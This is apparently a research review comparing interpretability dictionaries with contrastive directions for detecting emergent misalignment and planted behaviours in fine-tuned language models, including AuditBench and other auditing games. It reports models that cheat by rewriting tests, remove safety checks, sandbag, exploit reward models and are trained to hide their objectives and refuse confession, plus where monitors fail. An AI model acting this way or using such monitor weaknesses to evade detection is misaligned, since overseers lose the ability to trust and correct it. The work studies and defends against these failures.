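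Recognizing the relevant features is harder. The auditor would have read 57 other labels before reaching the toxic persona, and only two of those labels belong to features on the final list. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the 200 features with the largest changes in each direction were unrelated to alignment. Many concerned conversation structure, particular words or prompt format, so a feature for villains might stand out.

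Their results suggest that reading labels helps. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features chosen at random from the same top-200 pool. For each feature, they measured the highest misalignment rate it could produce without making too many answers incoherent. Depending on the model, these rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the features chosen by label. But the researchers already knew about emergent misalignment and deliberately looked for jailbreaks, deception and sarcasm. So although the control shows that labels contain information about what features do, it doesn't show that someone with no particular fault in mind would have chosen the same features.

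An auditor who recognized the right features would still need to show that the model's behaviour had changed. A label such as "sarcastic advice" could suggest prompts to try, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether their features could help someone build a test that would reveal the misalignment.

### How useful an early warning would be

As described above, the toxic persona feature rose early, with only 300 bad examples out of 6,000. The sarcasm features were less useful for detecting bad data. Models began to write vulnerable programs as the share of insecure code increased, before other kinds of misbehaviour rose above normal levels, so a conventional test also gave some warning.

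Across the fine-tuned models in the main study, the change in the feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. This result is less impressive because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to find the feature. The separation was also clearer with prompts designed to elicit misalignment than with ordinary instructions, and a developer who doesn't know what the problem is can't design such prompts.

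The reward-hacking model mentioned earlier provides a better test, because Wang and colleagues did not use it to select the feature. They had fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, for example by changing the tests meant to check them. The feature was more active in this model than in one trained on honest answers, but less active than in the broadly malicious models.

The cheating model had become more likely to claim knowledge it could only have gained with tools it didn't have, to remove safety checks, and to invent facts about events after its training. Steering with the toxic persona increased the last two behaviours but not the first. A developer who saw the feature become more active would therefore have a reason to investigate, but might look for the wrong fault.

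The team ran the search again on this model, using prompts from the three tests. As in the original search, they started with the tests and then looked for features. This time they found a feature for one character lying to another, which was the second most effective at increasing false claims about tools. A feature for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at increasing the removal of safety checks.

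Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten collections of human-written code and answers, some faulty and some good. Several of the resulting models scored as misaligned, but they were also increasingly incoherent, and their misalignment fell below 1% under a strict limit on incoherence. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. They concluded that this was probably a different effect, partly because good and bad data produced similar scores. If so, low activity was the correct result for this feature.

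Before any of these experiments, the internal version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, including unprompted recommendations of suicide. Fine-tuning it on harmless human data sometimes tripled that rate without making the model incoherent. A developer who monitored only the toxic persona feature would probably have missed this increase.

False alarms are possible too. Arditi and Chen were surprised to find that training on good medical advice also strengthened many of the features they had linked to misalignment, although bad advice usually strengthened them more. They suggested, with very little confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and that any further fine-tuning partly reverses this. A developer would therefore need to compare each training run with a harmless one of the same kind.

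Vetter and colleagues found another way to make a misalignment feature more active without making the model broadly malicious. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated their misalignment features, and found many about villains, domination and abuse. For each of 23 features, they fine-tuned a model on the thousand documents that most activated that feature, and the feature became more active in 21 cases. But training on raw documents mostly made the models write like web pages and did not produce coherent misalignment.

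Cleaning up the documents and pairing them with suitable questions didn't help either. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% and incoherence stayed below 10%. Answers based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment in the same model at the same learning rate. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did either the question-and-answer format or something about text written by a language model. Nobody has yet separated these last two effects, because that would require the same kind of answers written by people.

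### Attribution and the "provocative" feature

The first step of the original search could miss a feature that caused bad answers if its activity barely changed, and the feature would then never reach the steering stage. The search also required a version of the model from before the problem appeared. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both limitations with a method that needs only one model, provided that the model sometimes behaves badly and sometimes well on the same prompt.

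The method estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Let L be the model's loss on that answer, which is higher when the model considers the answer less likely. Removing a feature that promoted the answer should increase L. Testing this separately for two million features would take too long, so the researchers approximate the effect:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many other prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The second factor is how much further than usual the activation extends in that direction. The vector g is the gradient of L, which gives the rate at which L would change if the activation moved slightly. If g · d is negative, moving the activation along the feature's direction would make the answer more likely. Calculating g once is enough to estimate δ for every feature.

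Suppose the activation extends 3 units further than usual along a feature's direction. For a malicious answer, g · d is −0.2, so δ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. For a harmless answer to the same prompt, g · d is 0.1, so δ = −0.1 × 3 = −0.3. The difference is 0.9, which suggests that the feature favoured the malicious answer. The researchers average these differences over all the tokens and pairs of answers, and select the 100 features with the highest averages. The approximation works only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the distance, so they steer with the selected features as a separate check.

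The first study used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to examine a model that had become broadly malicious after training on bad health advice. The second used 148 pairs to examine a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, a fault close to sycophancy. In both studies, features chosen by attribution were more likely to steer the behaviour than features chosen by change in activity, and their average effect was larger.

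The same feature had the largest effect in both studies. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature because it made the model write in an aggressive, inflammatory style. They had not expected such different faults to share a feature. A developer would reasonably have treated malice and excessive agreement as separate problems, each with its own examples and direction.

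This connection between two known behaviours was unexpected, and finding it took more supervision than the original search. Someone had to sort answers into good and bad for each fault, as they would to find a contrastive direction. The feature would also have been easy to overlook from its label, because GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long political arguments about policy and ideology. Its relevance became clear only from the steered answers.

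### Blocking the features during training

If these features help cause emergent misalignment, preventing them from changing should reduce it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice and selected 20 features with a search much like OpenAI's, but they also considered features that had become less active. To be selected, a feature had to make the original model more misaligned when steered in one direction and the misaligned model less misaligned when steered in the other.

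They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty added to the usual loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is the square of any increase above a feature's activity in the original model if the feature had risen in the misaligned model, and the square of any decrease if it had fallen. Changes in the opposite direction are not penalized, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

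The aim was to train a model to give bad financial advice but behave well otherwise. This is a demanding test because the model has to learn one kind of bad behaviour without generalizing it. After normal fine-tuning, 40% of answers were misaligned on prompts that had not been used to choose the features. With λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21%, and almost no answers were incoherent. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

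Penalizing the 20 features from financial advice also reduced misalignment from other training data. Averaged over six subjects, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. This is good evidence that different kinds of bad training data produce misalignment in similar ways, at least in this model. The full search was also necessary, since penalizing random features, or the features that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

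When training continued for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether later layers, which the penalty doesn't directly affect, were responsible by freezing them, but misalignment still returned. It disappeared when, at each token the trained model wrote, they replaced its activations at the penalized layer with the original model's.

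The researchers repeated the search on the model in which misalignment had returned and found more features in the same layer that could steer it. Blocking these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during long training. The features from the first search contributed to misalignment, but the model could become malicious without them.

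## Whether contrastive directions would have missed the toxic persona

Around the time of OpenAI's search, two other teams reached similar results without a dictionary, by subtracting one average activation from another. One team started from misaligned answers and the other from a description of the trait, so only the second could have built its direction before anyone had seen the misbehaviour.

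### A direction built from misaligned answers

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a model that had already become broadly malicious and sorted its answers into aligned and misaligned ones. They used the difference between the average activations on the two sets as a contrastive direction. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding the direction to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

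Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that removing the direction at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at a single layer left 4%. Removing the same direction eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models trained on other data. Directions built separately for each model had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But all the models started as copies of one released model, so the agreement might not extend to others.

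It also depends on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the extraction on two larger models and included code in the training data. On Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. On Qwen2.5 32B, the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

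Removing the wrong direction could even increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. This is one test on a model that had little misalignment initially, and it doesn't include a random direction for comparison. Still, it suggests that a direction built from one known failure may not work on the next.

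The toxic persona feature, by contrast, was more active in GPT-4o whether the training data was insecure code or bad advice. That could be an advantage of dictionaries, or GPT-4o could represent the two cases more similarly than Olmo does.

### A direction built from a description

Chen and colleagues' persona vectors method doesn't require a misaligned model. It starts with a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). For evil, the model answers questions under some system prompts that tell it to be evil and others that tell it to be kind. The researchers filter the answers and build a contrastive direction from them. They can then measure how far any later fine-tuning moves the model along that direction.

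Nadaf describes persona vectors as the clearest result of this kind, because they predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour and could steer each trait up or down. He also lists limits that Chen and colleagues acknowledged. When they used the vectors to monitor responses, much of the correlation with behaviour came from differences between types of prompt, and the correlation was weaker within a single type. Steering against a trait at one layer did not always stop a model from acquiring it. Undesirable traits also tended to rise together, so a rise along the evil vector may not mean that "evil" best describes what changed.

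Nadaf's own experiment suggests how much a named contrast can capture before anything has gone wrong. He had Qwen2.5 14B write a response under a neutral system prompt, then read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. He repeated this for code and three other subjects and combined the differences into a small set of directions.

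These directions came entirely from a model that had never been misaligned. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray a reckless character on request, so he may have removed its ability to represent characters rather than something specific to misalignment. He also chose the contrast knowing that other researchers had linked emergent misalignment to personas. The experiment shows that "reckless" would have worked, but a team without that knowledge might have chosen a different word.

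### Seven trait directions against a small dictionary

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with a dictionary in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment during training by checking activations at regular intervals, without repeatedly testing the model's behaviour.

They chose seven traits from the safety literature: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it. They paired each prompt with 30 questions, so each contrastive direction used 150 activations per side.

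Every ten training steps, they saved a version of the model and ran 115 neutral prompts through it. They recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction since the start:

change in trait t = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · dₜ

Here dₜ is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. The researchers used fine-tuning runs on four datasets to train a regression that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the profile of all seven changes. They then tested it on 468 saved versions of four open models, from runs on three other datasets. They counted a version as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 versions exceeded this threshold.

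| What the monitor used | Regression | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms on safe versions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of change, without names | Linear | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total size of the change | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
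| Dictionary of 256 features | Linear | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

Much of the seven traits' advantage depends on using a random forest, which averages many decision trees and so can use combinations of traits that a linear regression can't. With linear regression, the traits did better than the dictionary but had a lower AUC than the unnamed directions, which came from a standard statistical summary of how activations changed during training.

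The dictionary was a weak version of the tool because it had only 256 features, while each activation in these models contains 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. A dictionary is normally useful because it provides a much larger set of concepts. Vetter and colleagues used public dictionaries with 131,072 features, 512 times as many, for three of the same four models. Someone could use those to run a fairer comparison without training new dictionaries of that size.

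Nghiem and colleagues also encoded the change in average activation, whereas OpenAI encoded the activations before and after training and then compared the features. These methods can give different results because an encoder has a threshold. Suppose a feature's value is ReLU(x − 2), where x is how well the activation matches the feature. If x rises from 5 to 6, the feature rises from 3 to 4. But encoding only the change gives ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, so the result doesn't show the increase.

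Even with a good dictionary, this would test detection. The researchers needed measured misalignment rates to train every monitor. In a follow-up test, they removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the training runs, and the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous versions. When they also removed a dataset of dangerous sports advice, it missed 68%. The directions for the seven traits hadn't changed, but without enough dangerous examples the regression could not learn which movements along them were worrying.

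The monitor also couldn't be relied on for advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavioural test did, 16 at the same saved version, and four later. It could still spare researchers from running the test on every version.

One comparison of methods for preventing misalignment is fairer to dictionaries in some ways, though neither of its methods starts from named traits. As Nadaf describes it, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed selected directions during fine-tuning. They took candidates either from a sparse autoencoder or from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and interpreted them before choosing which to remove. The benefit varied several-fold across models and between the two sources. Removing the leading principal components without interpreting them also prevented misalignment, but it destroyed the skill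 the training was meant to teach. Preventing misalignment while keeping that skill therefore required choosing directions by meaning, but the candidates didn't have to come from a dictionary.

### Detecting a change and explaining it

The total size of the change separated dangerous from safe versions with an AUC of 0.959, even though it doesn't identify any trait. Noticing that training has done something unusual may therefore be fairly easy, but it is harder to know whether it matters. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama and Qwen, the harmless answers produced changes 72% and 65% as large as the dangerous ones did, but almost never caused misaligned answers. The seven-trait profile distinguished these cases better than the size of the change alone.

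A developer would still learn little about the cause from the profile. They would see that a model was becoming dangerous, but not that it had begun to imitate sarcastic advice. Most of the movement was along one combination of traits, with less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The traits that mattered varied by model, and the researchers warn against reading the seven scores as separate measures of behaviour.

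Dictionary features can be more specific than a single direction. Besides linking obviously wrong advice to sarcasm, Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice particularly increased their feature for understatement and that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. A single direction for evil would reduce each case to one number. Soligo and colleagues built separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment, but they had to choose the kinds and collect examples of each.

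Researchers can also start with a named direction and use a dictionary to break it down, as Courtis and Hu did for personality. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies this approach to Chen and colleagues' three traits. The highest-ranking features for evil include one for jailbroken characters who offer harmful help and another for degrading and humiliating people. The paper interprets the features as different aspects of the trait that together give a fuller picture. This breakdown is more detailed than the single label "evil", but researchers found these features by starting from that label.

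A dictionary doesn't always divide a trait so neatly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice. One feature dominated the misalignment. Its similarity was 0.171 to a direction for a toxic persona and 0.175 to a direction for refusal. These were the highest values for any feature, and well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in a space this large, but they are too low for either direction to describe the feature well. The paper suggests that the feature combines several kinds of misbehaviour.

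The label "toxic persona" may also explain less than it appears to. Li and colleagues collected 822 chat prompts that a malicious model could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. These correlations somewhat overstate how well distance predicts evil answers, because they use averages over groups of prompts and the best layer for each model.

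In a related test on four models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average correlation of −0.75. Telling the same models to be evil produced an average of −0.08, with no consistent direction. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil character.

This doesn't refute OpenAI's steering results, since a persona feature could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data. But it does mean that neither the feature nor a contrastive direction explains why a fine-tuned model answers one prompt maliciously and another normally. Li and colleagues predicted some of this variation with another supervised direction, fitted to scores of how evil the answers were. When they added random tokens to the end of a prompt, projections onto this direction correlated with the resulting changes at 0.53 to 0.75. For the kind of direction Soligo and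 colleagues used, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.69.

### What a team would have found without the dictionary

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, from what their model wrote. Suppose they had not, and a developer had trained a model on insecure code with a set of contrastive directions ready. The set could not have included Soligo and colleagues' direction, which required misaligned answers that somebody had already recognized and sorted. But the developer could have had a direction for "evil", "toxic" or "harmful", and would probably have seen it rise if they checked it. In Nghiem and colleagues' comparison, the evil persona vector missed only 3.7% of dangerous versions.

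That is the strongest evidence that contrastive directions would not have missed the toxic persona, but it has two weaknesses. The vector wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe versions, even after the researchers had used known cases to set its scale. A developer without such cases would have had more trouble deciding how large a rise was worrying. The choice of traits also involved some hindsight. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), emergent misalignment first led researchers to persona vectors.

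The sarcasm features are a better example of what a developer working from a list might miss. A list of several thousand concepts would probably include a word as common as "sarcastic", but a developer worried about insecure code would have little reason to treat a rise in sarcasm as a warning. Nghiem and colleagues even put humour in a comparison set of seven concepts that they considered unrelated to alignment. In the dictionary search, the team found the connection between sarcasm and malicious behaviour by steering every candidate feature.

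A team could have run the same search on contrastive directions for named traits. The dictionary supplied the list of candidates, including some that people would struggle to name. Two examples are understatement and a feature Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 that makes the model write rhetoric about mobilizing the masses. A list of named traits that included power-seeking might have come close to the Gemma 2 feature, because most of the effective features in that study involved a pursuit of power and control.

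OpenAI's "provocative" feature, which increased both malice and undue agreement with users, is the hardest to reproduce from a list. Suppose the model represents provocation as p, and the directions for malice and undue agreement are

m = p + a
s = p + b

where p, a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine similarity between m and s is 0.5, so a researcher who compared the two would see that they overlap. Their average, p + ½a + ½b, would even steer both behaviours. But no weighted sum of m and s gives p alone, and nothing in the two sets of examples would suggest calling the shared part provocation. A dictionary could have a separate feature for p, though OpenAI's researchers needed sorted answers for both faults to find theirs.

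These cases suggest that a developer with a sensible list of directions would probably have detected the malice but probably not discovered how sarcasm or provocation contributed to it. This is a judgement about what people would have thought to try. Researchers could test it directly by giving one team a long list of named directions and another a large dictionary, then asking both to examine the same model without telling them what was wrong with it.

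## How dictionaries perform in blind tests on models with planted behaviours

The closest thing to that experiment is the auditing game, in which people or AI agents search a model for a behaviour that another team has planted. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

The team that planted the behaviour can give the same model to searchers with different tools, repeat the search and count the successes. This helps to separate the effect of a tool from luck. Finding a feature with a suggestive label doesn't count as a success in such a test unless it leads the searcher to the behaviour.

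### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic ran the best-known blind test in 2025, using a model whose hidden aim was to get high ratings from flawed reward models. Developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit.

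*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the model. The team first trained it on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. In these documents, for example, reward models preferred recipes with chocolate in them, even when chocolate didn't suit the dish, and marked down health advice that told people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to exploit the mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so.

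Four human teams then investigated. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective. According to *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software vendor Maxim AI, the fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. The others used a mixture of SAEs, unusual prompts and analysis of the training data.

Later accounts differ on why the three teams succeeded. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, write that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. According to Maxim AI, the three teams succeeded by discovering the invented documents in the training data. Both could be true if a team used a feature to decide what to search for in the data. The fourth team had neither the model's activations nor its training data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. To separate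 the two explanations, the organizers would have had to give one team a dictionary without the data and another the data without a dictionary.

Both methods in the game also benefited from training data containing documents that described the fault in plain English, which no developer can count on. The dictionary's own training had also included the altered model's activations and those same documents, so it could have formed features for the planted mistakes.

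### An open-source replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model based on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on the same documents, then on pairs of responses that favoured exploiting the mistakes, and finally to resist admitting what it was doing. They left five mistakes out of the pairs, and the model exploited those more often too, which suggests it had learned a general aim as well as a list of habits. But when they described new reward-model preferences in a prompt, the model favoured these only slightly more than other people's preferences, a difference within the margin of error.

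Two prompting tricks that worked on Anthropic's model failed on the copy. Asking the original model to write the user's next message revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the copy.

The researchers then tried a ready-made dictionary that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. They added up each feature's activity on the token that marks the assistant's turn, across all prompts in the paired data, and examined the 20 most active features. One of them, number 30277, was active where the model exploited a mistake. It responded to needless decimal points, film recommendations, reminders to vote, country populations in brackets and the invented documents about reward models.

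This is more than the dictionary provided in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test, where it had features for separate habits but none for the motive behind them. An auditor might still have overlooked the feature. In the original Llama it is mostly active on chemistry terms and other technical text, including some about machine learning, so an auditor would find no hint of a hidden objective in a label based on ordinary text. Only someone who studied the altered model's own responses would see the link between the habits, and a careful reader of those responses might notice "July has 31.0 days" without a dictionary.

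The researchers also knew the list of mistakes and chose their prompts from the training data. They did not steer with the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know the answer. Still, their result shows that a dictionary trained before the behaviour existed can contain a feature that tracks it.

### AuditBench's 56 models

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, and it distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Another holds conversations on many subjects and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts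 it produced. A dictionary search should be judged against this second agent's result, since that agent doesn't need a named trait either.

*AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are familiar faults, such as flattery, self-promotion and agreeing with users who are wrong. Others are harder to anticipate, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

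Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a model called PRISM-4 had shown it in tests.

The researchers also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Both used attempts to extract a confession, paired with responses edited to reveal nothing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate the edited responses. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also trained it to avoid the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

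Sheshadri and colleagues reported in their March 2026 summary that KTO training against confession reduced the confession rate on test prompts from about 51% to about 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models trained on conversations.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses, and the run succeeds if a judge model finds the true behaviour among them. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool, or 896 times per tool. With ten guesses, the agent can easily include stock answers such as flattery, so a tool's gain over chat alone is more informative than its success rate.

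Several of the tools prompt the model in unusual ways. Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write a user's message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its response. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the tool returns all the results together.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
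|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The dictionary helped little on any of the four types of model. On the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

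The five activation-based tools in the tests had mixed results. They were the dictionary, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict. On models that had learned from documents and then undergone SFT, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, mostly because of the oracles and one kind of steering. On SFT models that had learned from conversations, they changed the rate by less than one point. On KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 points if the models had learned from documents and by 3.8 if they had learned from conversations.

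The dictionary's best case was a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. On the version that had learned from documents and undergone SFT, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the dictionary added. The dictionary's features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. The gap could be partly luck, since this was the best case among 56 models, but the features did point to the right subject. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

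### How contrastive directions did

Contrastive directions also had mixed results. One tool steered with an honesty direction, found by contrasting honest with deceptive responses. This often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued the false confessions. The other steering tool contrasted responses that began with an invitation to confess with responses that began blandly. It was among the better activation-based tools, and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

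Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also built persona vectors for characters such as a pirate, a paranoid person and a cartoonish villain. These vectors did worse than the other two directions in preliminary tests, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

None of these experiments tested a long list of supervised directions, each for a named trait. An agent could have measured each model's activations along several thousand such directions and looked for unusual values. Any sensible list would include flattery, self-promotion and deference, so this method would have had a good chance of detecting those behaviours. The list would probably not, however, include partiality towards Anthropic researchers.

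That last behaviour closely resembles the earlier example of a model that gives worse advice to users who mention a rival company. None of the activation-based tools helped the agent find it. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to ask how the model treated people from other laboratories. This open-ended search used prompting to find a trait that few people would have listed.

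### Why useful evidence did not become correct answers

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour before any agent used it. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's results, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason was that agents neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with plain text completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

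Noisy output also distracted the agents. Those that read summaries of automated conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. The March summary describes a similar difficulty with dictionaries, where an agent that doesn't know what to look for can't tell which of the many listed features matter.

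Even a relevant feature did not always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The dictionary returned a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for cheating.

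This complicates Peng and colleagues' argument that errors do little harm in discovery because researchers can test a hypothesis directly. Testing was easy here, but the agent first had to infer "cheats on tests" from "programming problem formats", and the label was not enough for it to do so. In the headline study, by contrast, click rates had already identified the relevant features, and each label could serve as a hypothesis with little further thought.

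Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might succeed more often at interpreting vague features. The researchers expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. An agent that can interpret a vague feature might also be able to find the behaviour by conversation.

### Whether AuditBench tests dictionary search at its best

The agent received a finished list of features. The researchers ran each model on 50 generic prompts and recorded the 50 most active features at every token, using Goodfire's dictionary and its published labels. A 30-token prompt would produce 1,500 entries. To shorten the list, Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features for grammar and other low-level patterns, then discarded every token whose remaining features did not share a theme.

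This procedure does not compare the altered model with the original, so a feature that is strongly active in any helpful assistant will rank high whether or not training changed it. OpenAI's search for the toxic persona instead ranked features by how much their activity had risen. *AuditBench* would have allowed the same search, since the original Llama is public and the 55 other PRISM-4 models could have served as controls for the role-play. A crosscoder could also have made the comparison.

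The agent couldn't choose the prompts or steer with a feature either. Generic prompts are unlikely to activate a feature for praising Anthropic researchers if no Anthropic researcher appears in them. The filter for shared themes could also remove the most informative entry, because it would discard a feature for disloyalty if the other features at that token had little in common.

These choices make the test a poor imitation of the search that found the toxic persona, but they don't fully explain the dictionary's poor result. The activation oracles and the logit lens also used 50 generic prompts and no comparison model, and the oracles did considerably better than the dictionary. The conditions are also realistic for some audits. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model for comparison. A developer usually has earlier versions of its own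 model, but an outside auditor may not.

It is also unclear how much a comparison with the original model would have helped. Szablewski and colleagues tested several tools on small models with planted behaviours, mostly using the original model as a reference. They found so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they excluded the method from their main results.

*AuditBench* therefore gives good evidence that handing an agent a filtered list of active features is not an effective way to audit a model, but much weaker evidence about a search that compares two models and steers with the candidate features.

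In an online discussion of *AuditBench*, commenters disagreed about how far its results generalize. One called them a meaningful setback for using such interpretability tools in auditing. This commenter had expected tools that read activations to outperform the others, because the models had been trained to resist prompting but not to hide anything from those tools. Another replied that the results are evidence mainly against the best current tools, and less against better ones that researchers may yet invent.

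### Secret words and deliberate underperformance

Other games set narrower tasks. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to give clues about a word without revealing it, then used fixed tests, with no investigating agent, to compare ways of extracting secrets. These tests measure whether a tool's output contains the secret, but not whether an auditor who had never heard of the secret would recognize it, which was the harder step in *AuditBench*. The searcher also knows there is a word to find. Karvonen and colleagues' test on assumed gender suggested that a dictionary may not be the best tool even for such a restricted task.

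In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an auditing team had to work out which models were deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. After the game, the researchers applied a dictionary to two of these models, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, mostly using methods that the auditing team could have used.

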